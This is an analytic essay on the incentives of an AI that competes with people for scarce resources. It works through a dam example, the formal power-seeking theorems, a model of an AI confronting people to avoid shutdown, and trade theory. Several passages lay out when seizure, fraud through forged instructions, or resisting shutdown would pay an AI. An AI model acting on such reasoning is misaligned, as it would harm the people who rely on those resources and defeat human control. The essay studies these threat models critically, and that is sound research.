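# The incentives of an AI that shares scarce resources with humans

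## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals differ from those of the people around it may still need the same resources, such as energy, land, materials and computing power. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have argued since about 2007 over what such a system would do. Some expect it to take control of those resources and the production that depends on them. Others expect it to trade for what it needs, or to leave people alone and pursue its goals separately. They disagree mainly about how much the AI could make with the resources people use, how useful people would be to it, and how much it would lose in a fight.

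Suppose a dam supplies 100 megawatts of electricity, and nobody can add capacity for several years. A town uses 60 megawatts, and an AI in a nearby data centre uses the other 40. The AI's goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can. That goal doesn't involve the town, so the AI would not give up a single digit either to keep the town's hospital lit or to make it go dark.

An AI is indifferent to humans if its goal gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the world into regions and calls an agent indifferent to a region if its utility (the number it tries to make as large as possible) stays the same whatever state that region is in. Indifference is a weaker assumption than hostility. A hostile AI would give up resources to harm people, while an indifferent one harms them only when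 the harm comes with something useful to its goal.

An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it serves another goal, rather than for its own sake. The AI in the example has an instrumental incentive to get more electricity because electricity is useful to it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares such incentives to people's reasons for filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file, but most people do because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

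The electricity is also a shared input, a scarce resource that both sides can use and that one side's use denies to the other. A published algorithm is not a shared input, because the town loses nothing when the AI copies it. Hall, who expects AIs to become more ethical than people, still accepts in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that unless two agents have identical goals, each serves its own goal better by using such a resource itself than by letting the other have it.

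How much the AI gains by taking a resource from humans depends on the opportunity cost of leaving it with them, which is the value of the AI's best alternative use of that resource. For every megawatt that lights the town, the AI loses the digits it could have calculated with that power. But if the AI has no idle chips, it can't use an extra megawatt, so it loses almost nothing by leaving the power with the town until more chips arrive.

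The goal of calculating the digits of pi is insatiable, because pi has no last digit and more resources always let the AI calculate more. Bostrom is not sure that an AI told to calculate only the first trillion digits would be safer, because it might not stop once it had them. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, for example, could build them and then keep spending resources on checking the count and whether each one meets the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and using the extra resources had no downside. The last condition matters because a limited goal gives the AI very little to gain from more resources, so even a small downside may be enough to deter it.

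### When taking pays

Let v be what the AI could make from the inputs humans use, c the cost of taking them, and g what the AI gains from trading with humans and would lose by taking. Taking pays when

v − c > g.

All three quantities must use the same unit and cover the same period. In the dam example, the natural unit is output. Suppose each megawatt lets the AI produce one unit of digits a year. The town's 60 megawatts would then let it produce 60 more units, so v = 60. Seizing the dam would reduce its output by 20 units because of lost running time, damaged lines and the need for guards, so c = 20. The town's engineers maintain the data centre, and in return the AI does design work for the town. After accounting for that work, the arrangement adds 25 units a year to the AI's output. The AI would lose all 25 if it seized the dam, so g = 25.

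Seizing the dam yields the AI 60 − 20 = 40 units, 15 more than the 25 it would get otherwise. The AI needs no ill will towards the town to seize it.

A modest change would reverse this. Suppose the AI has idle chips for only 20 of the town's 60 megawatts. Then v is 20, taking the power uses up all 20, and the AI does better to keep its engineers. The same holds wherever people mostly use things the AI has little use for.

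Suppose v is 60 again, but only the town's engineers can keep the chips running. The AI would lose 50 units without them, and 40 is less than 50, so it trades. Only what the AI would actually lose counts in g, and that can be much less than everything humans contribute. If the engineers would keep working for an AI that had seized the dam, because it threatened them or because they still needed wages, their work doesn't count in g. The AI should also weight promised trade by how likely it thinks the town is to honour the arrangement. If it puts that chance at four in five, it should count 25 units of promised trade as 20.

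Seizing resources often carries a risk of failure. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes an AI that gives itself an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. It can instead cooperate and collect a sure reward. In the dam example, the AI at peace makes 40 units from its own electricity and 25 from trade, 65 in all. A successful seizure gives it 40 + 60 − 20 = 80. If it has an 80% chance of success and ends with nothing if it fails, the seizure is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 on average, one unit less than peace, so the AI leaves the dam alone. At 85% the average rises to 68 and the AI attacks. Near the threshold, a modest change in people's ability to stop an AI changes what it has reason to do.

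That sum treats every unit of output as equally valuable to the AI, which may not be true. Salamon considers AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough for n copies. If n is close to the number of copies the universe could hold, it prefers the gamble. Salamon also mentions an argument that for most AI designs the value of resources rises more slowly than their quantity. If that is right, sure gains from trade count for more, and a risky seizure for less, than they do in that sum.

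All three terms can change. An AI that builds more chips raises v, one that learns to do the engineers' work lowers g, and one that gets better at defending itself lowers c. Salamon expects a middle range of AI power in which both sides gain from a deal. Below that range, the AI is too weak to worry about. Above it, the AI is more likely to get away with a takeover than people are to keep their side of the bargain. Bostrom warns that a pi-calculating AI may cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more decimals, but would change its behaviour at once if it came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species.

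### Seized, outbid or left alone

People who ask whether an AI would "take our resources" can mean different things. One is seizure, where the AI gains control of the dam without its owners' consent. It could do this without violence by sending forged instructions to the dam's operators, and that kind of fraud may have a much lower c than force.

The town can also lose its electricity without the AI seizing anything. Suppose the dam's owner sells power to the highest bidder. The AI earns money from its design work and offers $300 for a megawatt-hour, while most households cannot pay more than $150. The owner legally sells to the AI, which leaves both of them better off and the town without electricity. By the comparison above, the AI chose trade, since it paid a price that the seller accepted. But the people who relied on the electricity may not be the ones who sold it. Residents who own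 shares in the dam get part of the money, which does nothing for a tenant who owns no shares and has lost electricity. So a proof that an AI would rather trade than take would still leave open whether people keep the things they live on.

The AI leaves the town alone if it neither takes nor buys the town's electricity, perhaps because it has moved to a desert and covered it with solar panels. The town keeps its 60 megawatts, but it may also supply nothing the AI wants. In that case g is zero, and only a low v or a high c protects the town. If the AI later finds a use for the dam or an easier way to seize it, it would lose no trade by doing so. Trading with the AI would give the town some protection against that change, at least while the AI cannot replace what the town supplies.

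Arguments for optimism about AI sometimes fail to distinguish these outcomes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention both Frank Tipler, who holds that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone, and writers who expect AIs to trade. Tipler's claim is about v and the claim about trade is about g, so one could easily be true and the other false.

### Where the dispute began

The modern argument that an AI has an incentive to take resources starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, is a robot built to play chess. Space, time,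 free energy and matter would all help it play more chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. He said that without careful design it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting being switched off, breaking into other machines and stealing.

In the terms used above, this is mainly an argument, and a good one, that v is above zero for almost any goal. It does not show that v is larger than c and g together, and the talk does not measure c or g.

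Bostrom discussed the size of v in more detail. He argued that with mature technology, an AI could turn basic resources to almost any purpose. It could run its own mind faster and for longer, make backups, or build defences, and such projects could use up more than one planet. He also expected acquiring resources to become much easier, since a single self-reproducing probe could start settling a large part of the observable universe. But an agent may not find acquisition worth the effort if it lacks an easy way to do it or competes with others of similar power. Much of his argument also concerns unoccupied space, where expansion takes nothing from anyone. Applying it to the town's dam requires a further step, which Bostrom covers only briefly. He says that an AI with such a goal would in many situations have reason to acquire resources without limit and, if it could, to eliminate threats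 to itself.

Hall made the case for trade in a chapter of *Beyond AI*. He argued that AIs would gain by trading with people even after becoming far more productive than them, because of comparative advantage, the principle that each side does best by specialising in what it gives up least to make. He also argued that theft pays only in the very short term, because most wealth in rich countries is intangible. In World Bank figures from 2006, natural resources made up 26% of total wealth per person in low-income countries and only 2% in high-income ones. Intangible wealth made up about 80% of the total in high-income countries, roughly half of it people's education and skills and half the value of their institutions.

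However, these figures measure what things are worth to people. An AI that has its own skills and doesn't need courts or schools might find little value in much of that 80%, while the 2% includes the kind of land and energy it could use.

Hall also thought that an AI with no fixed lifespan would behave better because it could face retribution forever. That holds if the retribution continues. If the fight ends in the first year, a longer future adds years of both v and lost g. In the dam example, v is larger than g, so patience makes seizure more attractive. Hall himself saw a related weakness in his argument, which is that gaps in ability could be much wider among AIs than among people, and an early lead in the race for resources could cancel the pressure to return favours.

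Mark Waser claimed more broadly in 2008, and again in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009), that ethical behaviour is an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, a pattern they tend to move towards from many different starting points. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) summarises his reasoning that an intelligence with enough foresight would see that disregard for others works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". This is an argument about c, and Fox and Shulman answered it in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is too powerful for humans to threaten. Waser replied with an argument about g, that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability wins in the end whether or not anyone can punish the AI. He conceded that a badly designed intelligence could still behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.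 His reply also does not rule out that an AI that values diversity could get it from other AIs, or from varied copies of itself, without keeping any humans.

Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence would refrain from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions, for instance when people can flee to a rival AI or when the AI has a lasting stake in what they produce. That conclusion still allows partial predation. The calculations above assumed that the AI would take either all of the town's electricity or none of it, but an AI with enough idle chips to use 20 megawatts might well take 20 and leave the town the other 40.

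## Decision models of a single agent

The dam example assumed values for v, c and g. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead start with an agent that has an arbitrary goal and can act anywhere in a simple universe, and they ask when it would leave one part of that universe alone. The agent is the only decision-maker in their model, and people are just part of the environment it acts on.

### How the model works

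The universe consists of n regions. One might contain the town and another an asteroid. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action there. The action and the current state together determine the region's next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines and techniques. At each step it allocates some of the pool to the regions. What it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there, so it can't lay a power line without cable, for example. Each action returns some resources to the agent, which may be more or less than it put in. Its pool at the next step is what it left unallocated plus what the regions returned.

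When the agent finally stops, it scores the state of each region and adds up the scores:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent chooses the plan that gives the largest total of the utilities Uᵢ across all regions, among plans that never use resources it doesn't have. Only the final states count, so how long a plan takes doesn't matter. If the agent is indifferent to region i, Uᵢ is constant, so the agent acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

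Suppose the agent puts resources R into a region and gets back R′. Its action is null if it gets back nothing new (R′ ⊆ R). A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what it used (R′ ⊇ R) and at least one action returns something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.

None of these terms measures harm to people. Bulldozing the town is a null action if the agent gains nothing from it, while buying the town's spare electricity at a fair price is a non-null action.

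### Three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i and has an optimal plan b. If region i offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources that b leaves idle or already allocates to that region, then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in region i.

To see why, suppose b takes only null actions in region i. Replacing them with the cheap lunch never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it would have had under b, so it can carry out the rest of b unchanged. Every other region ends up in the same state as before, and the agent doesn't care how region i ends up. The new plan therefore scores the same as b, so it is also optimal.

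That shows only that the agent has no reason to avoid taking the lunch. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it must take something. Let u be the highest score the agent can reach in the other regions without drawing any resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i supplies what the agent needs for a better plan b in the other regions, so that U(b) > u. Then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region i. This follows because the lunch and b together yield U(b) + k, where k is the constant score the agent gives region i, while a plan with only null actions in region i yields at most u + k.

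Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about region i to a limited degree. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between its scores for the best and worst states of that region. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ.

At worst, the lunch turns the region's best state into its worst. The agent then loses Δuᵢ of utility there but gains more than Δuᵢ elsewhere. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a blog post that explains the paper in plainer language, calls this the "defection threshold".

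Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult. Theorem 2 rules out only an AI that ignores a useful region altogether. It does not establish whether the AI takes the region's resources or trades for them, or how much it takes. Renting a roof in the town for solar panels counts as a non-null action there, and so does trading with the town for a thousand years.

### The Bit Universe

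Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Take two regions of four bits each. The human region starts as 0110, which is how the people there want it to stay, and the AI's own region starts as 0000. The AI gets one point for every 1 in its own region and w points for every 1 in the human region. Its best plan depends on w:

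| w | Human region at the end | AI's region at the end | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.3 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.9 | X11X | 111X | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

The indifferent AI has w = 0. It could leave the human region alone, burn two of its own zeros and use the energy to flip the other two, which would score 2. If it burns the four human bits instead, it gets enough energy to flip all four of its own zeros and scores 4. So u = 2, U(b) = 4, and Theorem 2 applies. Burning is a free lunch because it needs no energy and yields some. More generally, an indifferent agent burns every bit in the human region, or all but one, whenever the other regions contain at least as many zeros as the human region has bits.

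When w is above zero, the AI's scores for the human region range from 0 to 4w, so Theorem 3 applies if 4 > 2 + 4w, that is, if w is below 0.5. This AI also stops burning everything at w = 0.5. At w = 0.9 it spares the human 1s but still burns the zeros, although the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

At w = 2 the AI takes no energy from the human region and spends two units on it, but the people still lose the pattern they wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see this as the general danger, because human preferences are complicated and an AI with independent preferences will push the world to some extreme.

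But the toy world makes that outcome hard to avoid, because it allows only goals that count 1s. The general model also allows an AI that gives the human region 10 points if its pattern is exactly 0110 and nothing otherwise. That AI would leave the region as it is for 10 points and score 2 more in its home region.

### Trade and the missing opponent

In the model, trade is one more action that returns resources. The rule for the town's region might be that the AI gets maintenance if it delivers design work. The AI compares the best plan that includes this exchange with the best plan that includes a seizure, and it trades only as long as trading yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser may be right about AIs not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, since trade may well be the easiest way for such AIs to get resources.

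*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* doesn't work through a case with trade, but its Bit Universe can easily include one. Suppose the AI has plenty of zeros to flip elsewhere, and people give it a total of five units of energy as long as their four bits stay intact. The AI would trade if it had to choose between trading and burning the bits, but if it can do both, it collects the five units first and then burns the bits for four more. Since its utility depends only on the final state, a profitable trade protects people only while the AI has more energy to gain from it.

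The model's result depends heavily on what it leaves out. People in the model can resist, but only according to a fixed rule that the AI knows. They can't bluff, prepare in secret or change their minds about whom to supply. The AI also knows what each of its actions will do, so it never faces the 20% chance of being caught that Salamon considered.

Conflict uses up no resources unless the model's rules make it do so. If the AI had to use one unit of energy for every human bit it burned, it would gain nothing from burning them and, with w = 0, would have no reason to. A seizure that uses up fuel or destroys machines also isn't a cheap lunch, because it doesn't return everything that went into it. By the same definition, the paper's own example, building solar panels that later return the energy used to build them, is a cheap lunch only if the whole project counts as one action. An AI might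 still fight a war that uses up resources because it expects to gain more than it loses, but Theorem 2 doesn't imply that it will.

The human region must also contain resources that the AI can use. If the AI has no idle chips, more electricity doesn't allow a better plan, so U(b) is no higher than u. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that an AI would have nothing to gain from Earth, whose surface is rich in energy. They add that richer supplies in space would not change this, because their agent acts in all regions at once. Mining an asteroid gives it no reason to spare the town unless one project interferes with the other.

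Finally, the agent is outside the universe it acts on, and nothing that happens there can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that one could crudely represent its death by adding a state after which its actions have no effect.

### Fighting to avoid shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that can either comply with human control and risk shutdown, or confront people to remove that risk. The AI earns a reward r in each time step it runs. If it complies, people shut it down with probability p in each step, after which it earns nothing. If it confronts them, it takes a one-time loss C and gives up that step's reward. It then earns r in every later step, with no risk of shutdown.

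The AI's discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of the next step's reward, so a higher γ means a more patient AI. If the AI complies, it is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and a reward that far off is worth γᵗ times as much as one today. Adding up all the steps gives

value of complying = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

value of confronting = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

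With C measured in steps of reward, confronting is better if and only if C < C*, where

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, permanent control is worth 99 steps of reward and complying is worth 50.25. The difference, C* = 48.75, is the largest loss, in steps of reward, that the AI would accept to eliminate the risk. An AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk would accept a loss of only about 3.7 steps. If people never shut the AI down, p is zero and C* = −1, so it wouldn't fight even if fighting caused it no loss.

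The reward r is the same before and after the takeover, and the AI in this example gains no electricity. Its motive is to avoid being shut down. Even if it ran on its own solar panels in a desert and used nothing that people use, it would still have this reason for conflict as long as people could switch it off. The comparison between v − c and g leaves this motive out; to include it, one would have to add the output that the AI expects to lose through shutdown to v − c.

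Saklakov also assumes that the takeover always succeeds and that the AI is just as productive afterwards. Let q be the share of its full output that the AI could still produce without human cooperation. The value of permanent control then falls from 99 to 99q. If q = 0.5, control is worth 49.5, which is less than the 50.25 from complying, so the AI would not fight even if it lost nothing in the fight. The value is also 49.5 if the AI stays fully productive but the takeover succeeds only half the time and leaves it with nothing when it fails.

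But people can undo this by threatening the AI more. If they raise the risk of shutdown, p, from 1% to 10% per step, complying is worth only about 9.2 steps of reward. The same half-dependent AI would then give up about 40 steps of reward to take control. In Saklakov's basic model, p is fixed, although frightened people would probably raise it.

The formula doesn't support a conclusion as broad as Saklakov's, which is that without strong alignment or institutional measures, a capable and far-sighted AI will confront people by default. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an AI that doesn't care about people at all still complies if confronting them would lose it 50 steps of reward. For the general claim, Saklakov relies on a theorem Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, roughly, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Critics have attacked both that theorem and the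 one about cheap lunches.

### What the theorems leave unproved

A reader of the *Walkthrough* objected that a toy model cannot prove a claim about real AIs. It can only show that something similar happens in the model, and one must then ask how much the result depends on the details and how well the model matches reality. The post's author agreed. The reader still expected the effect to appear in a wide range of toy models and to matter in the real world.

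*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the model of regions directly. Thorstad accepts that an AI with no concern for humanity would treat people badly, but finds this unsurprising, comparing the AI to someone who cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The open question is why an AI would lack concern for humanity.

Thorstad also distinguishes three easily confused claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help an AI with many different goals, that many AIs would pursue power, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The third is the one that matters for human survival, and the first does not imply it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught.

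The point about degree applies even to an AI that is indifferent to people, because a non-null action can be very small. In the Bit Universe, the AI strips the whole region only because burning has no downside for the AI and each unit of energy is as useful as the one before. Real inputs may not meet those conditions. At the dam, an AI would stop before taking all the power if it had too few chips to use it, or if the last few megawatts were not worth the trouble of seizing.

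Thorstad also notes that the weight on the human region comes from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers, who could make it large so that resources flow into that region. One possible reply is that people still lose 0110 in the last row of the table, even though w = 2 is a large weight. Designers need the right score for each state of the region, and a large weight on the wrong score doesn't help. Thorstad answers that the complexity of human preferences is a separate claim, which the theorems don't support. This is correct, because the model contains no account of training and so can't be used to determine whether designers would get the scores right.

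In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) is fairly optimistic that an AI would not seriously harm people to achieve its goal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it can recognise the harm and object to it in conversation. The refusal is much weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do if it stood to gain a lot from the harm, because an AI can understand what people want and still give it little weight.

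However, the weight may not have to be very large. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in those states. The conclusion of Theorem 3 no longer follows once the AI's concern for the region, Δuᵢ, is at least as large as what the region's resources would add to its score elsewhere. A modest concern could therefore protect people if they mostly used things the AI had little use for, but it would protect them much less if the AI badly needed their electricity.

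Thorstad's strongest objection to the theorem by Turner and colleagues is an example called Dreamland. Their argument counts the states an AI can reach. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, whereas an AI that keeps running can reach many, so staying on is the better choice under most ways of distributing the same rewards among the states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states where the AI only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most AIs would choose to go there. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they can see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then we can't predict much about what an AI will do from the number of states.

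Dreamland undermines Saklakov's general claim but not the formula for C*. The formula assumes that the AI earns r while it runs and nothing after shutdown, instead of counting states. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that calculates digits of pi.

### How far unknown goals predict behaviour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions whether the usefulness of power implies that an AI would pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth, and the attempt might fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

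Gallow then supposes that we know nothing about an AI's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. Rationality makes such an AI somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its survival or bring it more resources.

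This result is compatible with Theorem 2 because the two are about different agents. Gallow draws an AI's desires at random over complete ways the world could be, including whether the town has electricity. An AI with such desires almost certainly has some preference about the town, and it is as likely to want the lights on as off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the AI has no preference about the town. So Gallow gives us good reason to doubt that an arbitrary AI would seek resources, but much less reason to doubt that the pi-calculating AI at the dam would, because we know its goal.

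Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar reply about human control. Being shut down early makes a goal that takes time harder to achieve, and this argument doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. An AI with such a goal has some incentive to make shutdown less likely if it regards the goal as settled and thinks it has nothing to learn from being overruled. It might make itself indispensable or influence the few people who control the switch, rather than fight.

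Clark concedes to Gallow that the size of this incentive is unknown, and that knowing only its direction is not enough to predict what an AI will do. The incentive can also reverse. An AI that is unsure whether it has the right goal may prefer to let people overrule it, if it expects them to do so for good reasons.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the claim that Gallow and Thorstad attack. In Tarsney's model, an agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, unless it has no preferences at all. Extra money, energy or computing power might extend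 the range in this way.

Real choices are rarely so clear, because most open up some possibilities and close off others. If the AI seized the dam, it would gain electricity but lose the engineers. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, because the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Ranking either position as more powerful would therefore not predict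 both agents' preferences.

The prediction that an AI will seek power is much stronger when the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power whatever their goals, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. The prediction is weaker in a world where many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is risky. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, knowing that power is useful may help relatively little in predicting what an AI will do.

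More power for an AI does not always mean less for people, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. They can't all have this power once they want different things and won't give way. The AI and the town are in that position over the dam, although one could still pay the other for the electricity.

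## Trade theory when both sides need the same input

The AI at the dam can pay for what it wants, instead of taking it, only if the town has something to sell. Comparative advantage, the principle behind Hall's case for trade, is the usual reason to expect that the town would have something, even if the AI were better at every job. The principle is sound, but it relies on assumptions that may fail for an input like electricity.

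### How the weaker side gains

Suppose the AI and the town's engineers both need designs and repairs. In an hour, the AI can make 20 designs or, using robots, do 5 repairs. An engineer can make 1 design or do 2 repairs, so the AI is faster at both. Each week, each side has 100 hours to work and needs 100 repairs.

The AI gives up 4 designs for every repair it does, while an engineer gives up half a design. The engineers therefore have a comparative advantage in repairs.

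Without trade, the AI spends 20 hours on its repairs and makes 1,600 designs in the other 80. The engineers spend 50 hours on theirs and make 50 designs. If the engineers instead do all 200 repairs and trade 100 of them to the AI for one design each, they end the week with 100 designs instead of 50. The AI makes 2,000 designs, gives 100 to the engineers and keeps 1,900, which is 300 more than it had without trade.

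Both sides gain if a repair trades for between half a design and 4 designs. The upper limit also caps an engineer's earnings at 8 designs an hour, because an hour of the engineer's work yields two repairs, which the AI could do itself in 0.4 hours.

If the AI became ten times as fast at both jobs, it would still give up 4 designs for each repair, and the engineers could still get up to 8 designs an hour in trade. This is why predictions of ever more capable AI don't change the minds of people who rely on the principle.

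### What the theorem assumes

David Ricardo gave the best-known example in 1817, in a chapter called *On Foreign Trade*. A given quantity of cloth takes 100 workers one year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and a given quantity of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer workers for both, but still gains by making wine and importing English cloth.

Ricardo's argument assumes that capital and labour don't move freely between countries. He noted that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both goods there. He thought this didn't happen because owners worried about the safety of capital they could not watch over, and because most people dislike leaving their own country.

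Those obstacles disappear over short distances. Mill wrote in *The Principles of Political Economy* that if the north bank of the Thames were the better place to make shoes, nobody would make them on the south bank, because the shoemakers there would move across the river and take their capital with them.

The shoemakers gain from the move because they can work on the north bank too, but an engineer can't follow the town's electricity into a data centre and become more productive there.

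The theorem also assumes that exchange is voluntary, meaning either side can refuse and keep working alone with its own inputs. An AI that could force the engineers to do its 100 repairs would keep the 100 designs it would otherwise give them in exchange. The division of labour would be just as efficient, but the engineers would gain nothing from it.

Transaction costs must also be small. An hour of an engineer's work saves the AI 24 minutes. If the AI needs longer than that to explain the job and check the result, it does better to make the repairs itself. An AI ten times as fast would save only 2.4 minutes, so greater speed can end the trade unless the AI also spends less time dealing with people.

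Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem only compares trade with no trade. Trading gets the engineers 100 designs, twice what they had alone, but they still starve if they need 150 to live on. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that anyone can find work at a low enough wage, but that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the wage will be enough to buy food.

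### When the energy can move

Now suppose that an hour of work takes one unit of energy, whoever does it. For an engineer, 0.4 units go to food and heating, which the engineer needs even when not working, and 0.6 units go to tools. Each side starts with 100 units a week, and the AI has enough idle machines to use all 200.

An engineer can use a unit of energy to make two repairs, worth at most 8 designs, while the AI can use the same unit to produce 20 designs. The engineers still have a comparative advantage in repairs, but the energy is now worth more to the AI than to them.

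If no cable connects the town and the AI, this makes no difference. The engineers do the repairs and end up with 100 designs, as before.

With a cable, the engineers can do better by selling energy, provided they own it. They keep 40 units for food and heating and sell the other 60 for 10 designs each, which brings in 600 designs. They spend 400 on the 100 repairs they need, which the AI now does for 4 designs each, and have 200 left. The AI has enough energy for 160 hours. It spends 40 hours on repairs for both sides and the other 120 making 2,400 designs. After the payments in both directions, it has 2,200. Both sides are better off than when the energy couldn't be moved, although nobody employs the engineers any more.

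But suppose a power company owns the 100 units that the engineers have been using, and a rival AI with similar abilities bids the price up to about 20 designs a unit. An engineer who earns 8 designs an hour can then buy 0.4 units with an hour's pay. That covers food and heating but leaves nothing for tools, and without tools the engineer can't work or earn a wage.

The table shows how many designs each side has left after meeting its need for repairs. Engineers can't meet that need if they have been priced out or if the AI has seized their energy.

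| Situation | Engineers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 1,600 |
| Trade, but the energy cannot move | 100 | 1,900 |
| Engineers own the energy and sell 60 units at 10 designs each | 200 | 2,200 |
| Engineers must buy energy at 20 designs a unit | 0 | 1,600 (the power company gets 2,000) |
| AI seizes all the energy | 0 | 3,600, minus the cost of seizing it |

If the AI would otherwise buy 60 units from the engineers, it gains by seizing everything as long as it loses fewer than 1,400 designs in doing so. If it would otherwise pay the power company 20 designs a unit, it gains as long as it loses fewer than 2,000. A high price benefits whoever owns the energy, but it also gives the AI more reason to steal. Without a cable, the engineers' energy is useless to the AI, and it could gain only the 100 designs it pays for repairs by using force.

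People can't afford to go on working if the AI gains more from using the energy itself than from their work. An hour of an engineer's work saves the AI 0.4 hours, but the energy behind that work would run the AI for a full hour, so the AI can outbid the engineer for it. If the AI were ten times as fast, it could make 200 designs from a unit of energy and would pay up to that much for it. An engineer's hour would still earn only 8 designs, which would buy a tenth as much energy as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a similar argument about the sunlight that falls on Earth.

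### Smith's argument from scarce computing

The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. AI needs computing power, which is always limited, and people don't use any. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200, but the computing the AI uses could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it to see a patient would therefore lose $1,000. The human doctor has nothing nearly as valuable as the engineering to do with her hour, so she sees the patient.

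Critics told Smith that computing would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for AI, which raises the opportunity cost of having an AI see patients.

Smith acknowledges an exception to this argument, because people need energy too. If more energy were enough to produce more computing, Smith writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. In the doctor example, suppose the energy and land that support her for an hour could instead supply the same amount of computing again, worth $2,000. She could not outbid that use with the $200 she earns.

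Smith doubts that energy alone will be the bottleneck. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing hard to produce. In the dam example, this is the case where the AI has no idle machines and so no reason to bid for the town's power.

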